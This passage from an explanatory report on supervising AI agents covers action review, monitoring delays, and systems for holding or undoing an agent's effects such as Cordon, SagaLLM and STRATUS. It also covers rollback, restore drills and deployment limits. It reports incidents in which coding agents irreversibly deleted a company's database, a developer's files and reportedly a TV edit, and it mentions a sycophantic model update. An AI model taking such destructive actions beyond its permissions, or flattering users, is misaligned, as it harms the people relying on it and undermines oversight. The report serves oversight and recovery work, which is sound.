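Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which might explain why they caught so few commands but doesn't easily explain why they caught fewer as the session went on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

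Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may keep approving because of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so a company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its agent should have more freedom.

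Approval requests often contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the request didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a command that appears to start a routine installation can run anything in the installation script. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action.

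Reviewing fewer actions can catch more mistakes. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 actions are harmful, and the company's risk ranking places eight of them among the riskiest 50. If the testers' rates applied, a reviewer who checked all 1,000 would on average catch fewer than one harmful action, while a reviewer who checked only the riskiest 50 would catch between one and two. That is still a poor result, so the company should also give its reviewer better evidence.

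### When agents produce more than people can review

Programmers have long used a kind of held effect called a pull request. A person or an agent proposes a change, and the shared code stays the same until somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to pull requests when a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

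| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, and because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

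He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews the company lost had been catching few faults. But developers reverse a change only after somebody recognises a fault, so this measure would miss slow damage that nobody has noticed yet. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

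### OpenAI's review delay

Review after the action can be slow even when an AI system does it. In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. An AI model reviewed what the agent had seen, reasoned and done, and finished within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people and aimed to shorten the delay.

The 30 minutes start when the interaction ends. Suppose an agent works for ten hours and deletes something important in the first minute. If the whole session counts as one interaction, the review may come ten and a half hours after the deletion. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour will have taken about 1,000 by then, and many of them may build on the mistake. If the monitor instead reviewed the work every 15 minutes, and each review still took up to 30 minutes, the longest wait would be 45 minutes.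 But the monitor would have less evidence each time, because each review would cover only the work up to that point.

Later, in July 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors a session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user. In October, an OpenAI executive said the company monitored its models in real time during tests. The ten-and-a-half-hour wait wouldn't apply to a session monitored in this way. But if the system doesn't pause the session itself, somebody still has to act on an alert. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests.

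### Holding a whole task with Cordon

Cordon, a system Chen and colleagues introduced in June 2026, holds all the effects of a task and checks them together. It sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes files, Cordon makes the changes in a temporary copy, which the agent can read and keep working on. When the agent sends a message, Cordon holds it in an outbox. It also records which information the agent used to produce each result.

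Before anything becomes final, Cordon checks the whole set of changes and messages against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. If they pass, it applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards them. After a message has gone out, Cordon can only keep a record to help people compensate for any harm.

This gives the reviewer evidence that a single request lacks. In one test, a clean-up command would have deleted files only in a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a location check could have let it through. Cordon had the full list of files to be deleted, which was longer than the policy allowed, so it discarded the deletions. In another example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal by itself, but Cordon's records connect the key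 to the message.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, which combined nine types of existing defence with five kinds of risk. With no defence, the harmful effect went through every time. Their versions of the existing defences stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon caught it in time in all 45. But Chen and colleagues built the tasks themselves and based their definition of a violation on the rules Cordon enforces, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well Cordon handles harms those rules don't cover.

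The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when the test approved every request, an increase of 22.7%. When the test rejected risky requests, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because some tasks ended early. Not counting the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. Approval therefore accounted for roughly 12 of the 31 seconds, at one request per task. If a person took 30 seconds to answer, the average would rise to about 49 seconds, nearly twice the time without Cordon.

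In 15 trials of recovery from a failed step, Cordon took a median of about four milliseconds to discard the bad work and restore the files, and the agent could continue every time.

Cordon didn't noticeably affect the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent's score with Cordon rose from 87.5% to 90% in one and stayed at 100% in the other. Those scores don't measure how often a person would have to approve something harmless. Cordon also can't hold effects it can't observe, such as those of an unsupported plug-in.

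### A decision rule

A company can decide whether to review each kind of action before or after it happens by considering the action's reversibility class, severity and repair window, along with the company's own measured response time. It should use a slow response time, such as the slowest of 19 drills.

1. If the action changes nothing, let the agent act and keep a record. If the agent has read private data, apply the rest of the rule to anything that could send it out.
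2. If people can restore or compensate for the effect, add the time that repair takes to the slow response time. If the total fits within the repair window, and the damage before then would be tolerable, review afterwards.
3. If the total doesn't fit, or nobody can undo the effect, hold the effect until somebody has checked it.
4. If the agent needs the effect immediately to continue, use synchronous review. If no reviewer is available, the agent should leave that step undone.
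5. If the effect is irreversible but minor, let the agent act up to a fixed number of times before somebody checks.

A hold that ends automatically after a delay is safe only if the delay is longer than reviewers take to respond when they are slow. If a company holds emails for one hour and nobody checks them for three hours, bad emails still go out. A hold that ends only when somebody approves the action avoids this problem, but work can pile up while it waits for approval.

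The shop took 77 hours to recognise its doubled refunds. Suppose it takes another three hours to stop the agent and repair the damage, for a total of 80 hours, and that its slow responses to other mistakes take just as long.

| Action | Repair window | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | None needed | No separate review |
| Edit an unsent draft | 30 days | Afterwards |
| Issue a $40 refund | Until midnight | Hold until checked |
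| Write to a customer about a complaint | None | Hold until checked |
| Send a standard thank-you email | None | Send, up to a daily limit |
| Delete an account | 30 days | Afterwards |

If the shop doesn't want to make customers wait for refunds, it could have somebody check the day's refunds at 10 p.m. every night and cancel the wrong ones before midnight for $1 each. It would then need to hold only the refunds that the agent issued after the check began. So by responding faster, the shop can sometimes review an action after it happens instead of before.

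The rule is more permissive about deleting accounts than Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, which requires approval for every R3 action. Their policy is better for a shop that has never tried restoring an account from its hidden copy. If the shop has tested this and can do it within 80 hours, a 30-day window leaves plenty of time. But a customer could still be without her account for more than three days. If she needs it to return a dangerous product, the shop should check the deletion first.

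The company also has to add up the time needed for the reviews that the rule requires. If the shop holds 250 refunds and emails a day for review and a person needs 30 seconds for each, the checks take just over two hours. If nobody has that much time, the shop should give the agent less to do or change the deployment so that fewer actions need a check. Otherwise the reviewer will probably start approving actions without reading them.

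## Building a rollback that works

A company can review actions after they happen only if someone can undo the bad ones. The shop's rule for deleted accounts, for example, assumes that a manager can restore an account from its hidden copy within 80 hours, but that figure is a guess until someone has tried it.

### Four ways to undo a change

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system, such as a database, at one moment. Restoring a snapshot is the strongest rollback method because it reverses even the changes nobody knew the agent had made. But it also removes every good change made since the snapshot.

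Versioned storage keeps the earlier versions of each file or record. An engineer can return one customer's address to Tuesday's version without changing the others, if she knows which records the agent changed. Records restored to different times may contradict each other. For example, an order might go back to "unpaid" while its payment stays on file.

A soft delete hides data at once and destroys it only after a set period. It is quick and easy to reverse, but it protects only against deletion. If the agent overwrites an address, there is no hidden copy of the old one.

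A compensating transaction, such as a refund, is the weakest of the four, but often the only one that works on another company's systems.

Most companies need several rollback methods. When an agent corrupts a single record, staff should start with the narrowest method that covers the damage, because broader methods disturb more good work.

### How much work, and how long

Engineers describe a restoration by its recovery point, which is how much recent work is lost, and its recovery time, which is how long the restoration takes. When the shop lost its database, the recovery point was at most 15 minutes and the recovery time was an hour and 40 minutes.

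Reducing recovery time and reducing the amount of lost work require different changes. Copying 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about two hours and 47 minutes. If staff also need half an hour to find the right copy and 45 minutes to check the result, the recovery time is about four hours. Faster disks would shorten that but wouldn't reduce the amount of lost work, which depends on how often copies are made.

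A 15-minute recovery point also depends on the newest copy being clean. If an agent starts corrupting records on 1 March and staff notice on 11 March, every copy from those ten days contains some of the damage. Restoring the whole database from the last clean copy then loses ten days of work, plus up to 15 minutes between that copy and the first corrupted record. Slow detection therefore increases the loss, however often the company makes copies.

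### Cancelling a trip in reverse

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to organise compensation. It divides a long job into steps that each take effect on their own, and pairs every step with an action that would offset it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) labels the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and the compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. If T₃ fails, the software runs C₂ and then C₁.

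Here an agent books a trip in three steps, and the last one fails. The prices are invented.

| Action | Result | Traveller's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the flight for $400 | Booked | $400 |
| T₂: book the hotel for $300 | Booked | $700 |
| T₃: book the train for $60 | Sold out | $700 |
| C₂: cancel the hotel | Full refund | $400 |
| C₁: cancel the flight | Refund minus a $50 fee | $50 |

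The software doesn't run C₃, because there is no train ticket to cancel. It cancels the other bookings in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first might break the terms of the hotel refund.

The traveller has lost $50 and has no trip. If she finds another train an hour later, somebody else may have bought her seat on the plane. Other customers may also have seen the flight listed as full while she held that seat, because a saga, unlike an ordinary database transaction, can't hide unfinished work.

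Real bookings involve complications that the table leaves out. If the train company's website stops responding, the agent has no confirmation of whether it bought a ticket. It has to check before it cancels the other bookings, or the traveller may be left with a ticket for a trip she is no longer making. If a cancellation fails, the software has to try again, using the same reference number each time so that two requests don't produce two refunds. After several failures, it should pass the problem to a person.

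A saga also starts cancelling only when a step visibly fails. If the agent books a hotel in the wrong city, all three bookings succeed and stay in place until somebody notices the mistake. By then the hotel may no longer give a full refund.

### SagaLLM's record of finished steps

Chang and Geng built SagaLLM to apply sagas to groups of AI agents. It records each agent's actions, which later steps relied on them, and the details needed to reverse them, such as confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines. It keeps this record outside the language model because models can lose track of details during a long task.

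They tested it on four planning problems from two scenarios, not on live bookings. In one problem, a group of friends has to collect passengers, a gift and some clothes before a wedding photograph at 3:00. At 1:00 an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan that sent the driver to the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan. A fixed record of finished steps is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The mistake would be serious in a saga because an agent can't cancel a booking it has forgotten.

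Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though OpenAI's o1 also produced a plan that got everyone there on time. They don't give a success rate over repeated trials, and no airline or hotel had to accept a cancellation. The tests are a reason to keep the record outside the model, but they provide little evidence about how often compensation works.

Kang and colleagues later tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions on their airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Average scores rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and task type and fell in the other 11. They warn that their version is an adaptation of the original.

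### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the job of undoing changes to a separate agent. The system repairs faults in cloud services, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. Before each attempt, it records the state of the service. One agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted total of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.

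If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it has risen, or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one example, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. In another, severity rises from 15 to 22 partway through and ends at 11, so the changes stay.

STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent change the service at a time, so an undo can't erase another agent's later work.

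Chen and colleagues measured how much the undo helped on 13 repair problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Try again from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | about 20 minutes |
| Undo the last attempt, then try again | 9 | about 14 minutes |

Retrying without an undo solved only one more problem, because failed repairs left the service in a worse state. This is good evidence that rollback helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, though the sample was only 13 problems and the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second set, but it solved eight of the nine by restarting parts of the service. Restarting cleared the planted faults but might not clear a lasting fault in a real service.

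Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a service in a worse state than it found it, if every undo is exact. They concede that exact undos are hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems. The severity score also counts only visible problems. At the clinic, no machine failed and no alert sounded, so a system using this score would have kept the wrong doses.

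### When a restored agent repeats itself

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are records of the agent's state that an operator can restore after a crash. Restoring one also removes the agent's memory of what it has done since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays someone $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays again.

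Banks can usually recognise a repeated request by its reference number. But an AI agent restored from a checkpoint may rewrite the request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The tests used one model and one set of tools, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

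Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including duplicate emails and double charges to customers. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. When a restored agent makes a request, a second AI model would compare it with the log. If the request repeats a logged payment under a new number, ACRFence would return the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient is different, it would block the request until the agent explicitly started a new line of work. They didn't build or test this, and they point out that the second model could misjudge a request.

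*Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the work by measuring how five agent frameworks and three storage systems behave when an agent resumes. It also provides a fix for the software that saves the checkpoints.

A company can prevent some duplicates more simply by having ordinary software create the reference number and save it with the order, where restoring the agent won't affect it. A repeated request then carries the same number, and the bank can reject it. Any service that accepts single-use approvals should also keep its own list of used ones, because restoring the agent may erase its record of having used an approval.

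### What the agent remembers

Some agents keep notes, preferences and unfinished tasks from one job to the next, so staff may correct a database but leave the mistake in the agent's notes. If the clinic's agent had saved a patient's "usual dose" from a wrong entry, it could write the wrong dose back a week after the pharmacist corrected it.

Few researchers have dealt with this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It finds more work on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, recovering or deleting it. The survey covers research, not commercial products, and Ding and colleagues don't claim it is complete. They set a demanding standard for recovery, asking whether people can reverse both a stored item and the decisions that relied on it.

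Erasing everything the agent has learned since the mistake isn't ideal either, because the agent may then repeat the mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore the agent's surroundings and working context but keep separate notes on what went wrong. These notes describe past attempts and leave out the agent's current position, which the restoration has changed. On three sets of long tasks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

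### How rollbacks fail

#### The copy is in the same place

The developer whose agent deleted 48,218 files had kept his project's history in the same folder tree as the files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Git could still list thousands of filenames afterwards but couldn't recover the files' contents, so a quick check of the list might have suggested that the backup had survived. In the article, the developer admits that he wasn't properly using GitHub, which could have kept a copy on another company's servers.

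A second disk that mirrors the first isn't enough for a rollback, because it mirrors deletions too. The backup also needs a login that the agent doesn't have, or the agent could delete both the original and the backup.

People sometimes recover data without a backup, but they can't count on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had no daily backup when an agent deleted his home directory. He pieced most of his data back together from saved code, software configurations and logs of the agent's sessions.

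#### The backup does not work

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 said it had lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. TV4 postponed the season's start from 22 November to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that, according to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, an AI agent deleted the edit from a server at the production company, Mastiff.

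TV4 disputes this. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor", though Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that the channel's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, did not rule out AI involvement. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents but better evidence about backups, because Lindqvist said that Mastiff's backups had failed. KultureGeek's *The Challenge* reports that she called this the big problem. The raw footage survived, but editors have to repeat several hundred days of work.

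With a working backup, Mastiff might have lost only an afternoon. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't tell whether the backup was missing, damaged or out of date. A company may discover any of these faults only when it tries to restore something.

#### The restoration erases good work

The tests on files, Git and SQLite showed that undoing a mistake can also remove work people have added since. Staff usually find out when colleagues complain that recent work has vanished, and may never find out.

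To avoid this, they can restore the old copy separately and compare it with the live system. The clinic could use the agent's log to list the 6,000 entries it had changed, then restore the earlier dose only where nobody had edited the entry since. A doctor or pharmacist would have to settle the rest. This would be slower than replacing the whole database, but it would keep five months of correct entries.

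If staff do have to restore everything, they should choose the latest copy that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, because an earlier copy would lose more work than necessary. Yu and colleagues use the same rule for agents.

#### No clean copy is left

According to Google's published account of its 2012 music deletion, about 73% of the missing tracks were still on tape when engineers traced the fault a month later. The clinic's last clean copy, however, had already expired when the pharmacist noticed the errors. In that situation, staff can restore the oldest copy without technical trouble, but it will contain the same mistakes.

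A company should keep backup copies for longer than the longest time it expects detection to take, plus the time it needs to respond. It doesn't need to keep every daily copy. With 30 daily copies, 26 weekly ones and 24 monthly ones, it can go back two years using 80 copies instead of 730. The disadvantage is that, for an old fault, the nearest clean copy may be a month older than the first error.

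#### The effect is outside the system

If the shop restores its database to 1:45, the orders from 1:45 to 2:00 disappear from its records. The payment company still has the customers' money, and the customers still expect their parcels. The shop may not learn of the problem until a customer complains several days later. If a restored agent repeats a payment, the error is just as hard to detect from the agent's own history, which shows only one payment.

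After every restoration, staff should compare their records with those of banks, suppliers and other outside companies. The shop found most of its missing orders this way. The comparison can reveal that an agent has sent an email twice, but it can't recall either copy.

### A restore drill

The drills described earlier measure how quickly people notice a fault, and a restore drill measures whether they can then repair it. The shop could run one with a two-hour limit for restoring the database.

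| What to restore | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| One customer's address, from a random day in the past 90 | The address is right and no other record has changed |
| An invented account, 29 days after its deletion | The customer can log in and see her old orders |
| The whole database, on a separate server | At most 15 minutes of orders are missing, and a test copy of the shop runs within two hours |
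| A sample of records from the oldest copy | The records open, and the copy is as old as the schedule promises |
| The agent, from a checkpoint before a test payment | The simulated bank has recorded one payment |

Someone who didn't build the backup should run the restore drill, using only the written instructions, and some drills should take place at a weekend. The person running the drill shouldn't borrow the usual engineer's login, because that engineer may be unreachable in a real emergency. Restoring to a separate server keeps a mistake in the drill from damaging live data.

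She should note when she gets access, finds the right copy, finishes copying and finishes checking, and when staff could start work again. The recovery time includes all of these steps. If copying takes 40 minutes but finding a password takes two hours, faster storage won't help much.

The shop should decide what counts as a pass before the drill starts. Staff should compare the number of records with the number saved when they made the copy, open a random sample, and check that the contents match, because a "restore complete" message isn't enough. Even a perfect restoration fails if it takes three hours and the limit is two.

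Thirty passes in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If one restoration in ten failed, the shop would still have a 0.9³⁰, or 4%, chance of passing all 30. The highest failure rate that 30 passes leave open at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer, 10%. If one of the 30 drills fails, the limit rises to about 15%.

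To get the limit below 1%, the shop would need 299 passes without a failure. At two drills a year, that would take about 150 years. Software that restores a random sample every night could reach that number in ten months, but it would test only the copies, not whether a person can find the instructions on a Saturday.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real failures. Thirty restorations of the same database in one month share the same staff, software and passwords, so one unnoticed weakness could affect them all. The shop will learn more by varying the systems, the staff and the age of the copies it restores, and by repeating the drills whenever it changes its storage or gives the agent a new tool.

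## Changing a deployment so that a failure changes category

A company can turn a concentrated failure into a diffuse one without changing its agent. For example, it can keep deleted data for longer, or let the agent do less before someone checks its work. In April 2026, the software company PocketOS lost its main database in seconds. Its storage provider, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion they made on its website, but no time if a program sent the same instruction.

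### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a volume, a cloud disk rented from Railway. On 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. The agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

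Some rental companies then had no record of customers who had come to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, believed he had lost three months of data and began rebuilding it from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had already built a safer way to delete a volume, which the company's Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume on the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, the system starts a 48-hour timer and emails the customer's administrators. If one of them cancels the deletion, the system restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data when the timer runs out. If the timer process fails, the system keeps the volume and reports the error.

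When a program requested a deletion through Railway's API, the software applied the delay only if the request asked for it and included details of who had made the change. Otherwise, it deleted the volume at once. Applying the delay by default would have been safer.

Reports disagree about the dates of the deletion and the recovery. Live Science dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, which must be right because Crane wrote on Saturday that more than 30 hours had already passed. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies Saturday by calling Sunday 26 April the day after the incident. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows his message with Monday's date, probably because of a time difference.

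The accounts also disagree about how long the recovery took and whether it worked. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told Leib that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. But Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes Crane's earlier post, in which he says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and got a reply. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. The 30 minutes therefore cover only the last step of the recovery. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, as Crane had feared on Saturday. Both companies later confirmed the recovery.

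Detection took at most ten minutes, while the response took about two days. PocketOS spent nearly all of those two days waiting to learn whether anyone could restore its data.

Railway explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters, whether or not those customers have set up backups. These copies probably saved PocketOS, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. He adds that the customer's ordinary backups had only looked unavailable after the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour soft delete to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

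The loss of the database was a diffuse failure on the repair view, because Railway reversed it. But PocketOS couldn't have known beforehand that the data would be recovered, and the recovery couldn't undo the two days its customers had spent without their records.

### The customer who got a different answer

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost a live database, as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). When the customer asked Railway for any earlier copy, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* gave customers the same warning.

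The employee didn't mention the off-site copies, and the thread closed automatically when nobody added to it. The customer had also written to Railway elsewhere, so the data may have been recovered another way. If it wasn't, two customers lost databases through the same operation within two weeks, and only one got its data back. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views and the chief executive's attention, and most customers can't count on either. A company shouldn't list an action as restorable just because its provider once made an exceptional effort for another customer.

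### One deletion, four designs

Suppose a rental company keeps photographs of its cars on a separate storage volume. Staff take them at pick-up and return, but look at them only when a customer disputes a charge for damage. At 5:00 p.m. on a Friday, an AI agent deletes the volume. Nothing stops working, so unless somebody receives a notice, the company finds out at 5:00 p.m. on Monday, when an employee needs a photograph.

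| Design | Response time | Repair window | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion, backups on the same volume | 72 hours | None | Concentrated |
| Immediate deletion, nightly backups stored elsewhere for 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days, except for Friday's photographs | Diffuse |
| 48-hour soft delete, with a notice to administrators | 2 hours | 48 hours | Diffuse |
| 48-hour soft delete, without a notice | 72 hours | 48 hours | Concentrated |

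When the backups are on the same volume, discovering the loss sooner doesn't help, because an employee who opened the folder at 5:01 on Friday would still have no backup to restore from.

Separate backups give the company plenty of time, but the newest copy dates from the previous midnight, so the photographs that staff took on Friday have no repair window. If the company couldn't tolerate losing a day's photographs, it needs more frequent copies.

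The soft delete with a notice loses nothing if somebody reads the notice in time. In the table, an administrator reads it at 7:00 p.m. on Friday. If she doesn't read her work email until 9:00 a.m. on Monday, her response time is 64 hours. The 48-hour repair window closed at 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, so the failure is concentrated. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday closes before Monday, and the PocketOS deletion also happened on a Friday.

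Without a notice, the soft delete leaves the company no better off than immediate deletion with shared backups. The data survives until Sunday evening, but the company doesn't look for it until a day later. Keeping deleted volumes for seven days would make this failure diffuse even without a notice.

If the volume held a live database like PocketOS's, staff would notice the loss within minutes, and the lack of a notification would matter much less. A company should therefore make this comparison for data it rarely opens as well as for systems it would miss immediately.

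A deployment can also combine separate backups with a soft delete and a notice. If administrators miss one notice in ten and one restoration in ten fails, the chance of both going wrong is 1%. That assumes the two failures are independent, which they won't be if one login can delete both the volume and the backups.

### How Railway's soft delete has worked since

Customers' questions on Railway's support forum give some idea of how the soft delete works in practice. They don't show how often it succeeds, because a customer who restores a volume without trouble has no reason to ask for help.

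In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), shawn-gay wrote that a customer deleted a volume by mistake on 5 May 2026 and noticed within minutes. Railway's automated support replied that the customer could restore the volume within 48 hours through an emailed link, which is how the design is meant to work.

In July a team also noticed a deletion in time to reverse it, but still lost its data. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes how the team could still see the deleted volume in a list and tried to reconnect it to a service. The software reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. Railway later explained that a soft-deleted volume is frozen and that the emailed link was the right way to recover it. The team lost only development data, but it would have lost a customer database in the same way.

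A delayed deletion can also be mistaken for a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume on purpose, seeing it still listed, and repeating the deletion several times. The success message didn't mention the 48-hour delay, and the dashboard didn't show the volume. An agent could make the same mistake and try something more drastic.

A soft delete can cause a failure of its own. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had reattached a deleted production volume, and the website that used it was running again. Railway was still due to destroy the volume on 12 August unless somebody cancelled the deletion through the emailed link. Anyone who took the working website as proof of recovery could have lost the database a second time.

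A company can avoid much of this trouble by including the provider's actual recovery steps in its restore drills. It should also send notices to a shared inbox that somebody checks at weekends, and show the deadline wherever staff or agents can see the deleted item.

Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS problem can't happen again. This may be true for deleting a volume, but customers can lose the data on it in other ways. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May after replacing a volume's contents. The reply was that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, ebuka101 reported that when an engineer at another company deleted a live environment (a whole working copy of a project), Railway called the deletion final. Railway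 may have changed that rule since.

Deleting tables inside a database doesn't start the timer either, because the volume still exists. docrocket-mad lost data this way and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same kind of off-site copy that Railway had described after the PocketOS incident. A continuous record of changes is a better defence. In *Point-in-Time Recovery*, Railway describes keeping such a record in separate storage, from which a database can be restored to any moment the archive still covers.

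A company that adds a soft delete should recheck its inventory of actions for every other route to the same loss. Otherwise it may move one action from R4 to R3 and leave a similar one at R4.

### Limiting what an agent can do before someone responds

In some failures, the total damage an agent can do matters more than deletion. The voucher company's agent makes up to 1,000 decisions an hour, each of which could waste $5. If a loss of $60,000 would be serious, the agent could cause that loss in as little as 12 hours. The company takes 24 hours to respond, so the failure is concentrated.

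A rate limit reduces k, the number of decisions the agent makes before anyone can correct it. At 400 decisions an hour, the agent would need 30 hours to waste $60,000, which leaves the company six hours to spare. A limit on the total number of vouchers is stronger. If the agent has to stop after 10,000 vouchers until somebody reviews them, it can't waste more than $50,000, even if the reviewer is away for a week. Software has to enforce the limit. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but it couldn't block any orders. Neither limit helps with an action that does serious damage the first time.

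A cap on parallel agents also reduces k. Ten agents, each limited to 400 decisions an hour, could waste $60,000 in three hours. The company therefore has to apply its limit to all the agents combined or run fewer of them.

#### Gradual release

Companies often release new software to a small share of users first. This reduces the number of decisions at risk, but also the number of results that reviewers can learn from. Suppose the voucher company gives 1% of its customers a new version of the agent, which makes ten decisions an hour. Its reviewers have time to check 20 an hour, so they can check every decision.

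If the new version's error rate is 2% instead of 1%, the simple CUSUM formula gives a delay of about 2,350 reviewed decisions before the alarm.

| Release | Time before the alarm | Extra mistakes | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | about 5 days | about 1,175 | about $5,900 |
| 1% of customers | about 10 days | about 24 | about $120 |

The fault takes twice as long to detect in the small release but does about one-fiftieth of the damage. The company loses most of this benefit if it releases the new version to everyone after two days.

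Reviewers also have to look for the right fault. OpenAI first tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but a longer trial would have helped only if reviewers had been checking for flattery.

Limiting a fault to a small share of use reduces its damage but can also help hide it, as happened with the first of Anthropic's faults in August 2025. Before each expansion, a company should therefore ask whether its reviewers would have recognised the faults it most worries about, and whether they have seen enough results to do so.

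#### Narrower permissions

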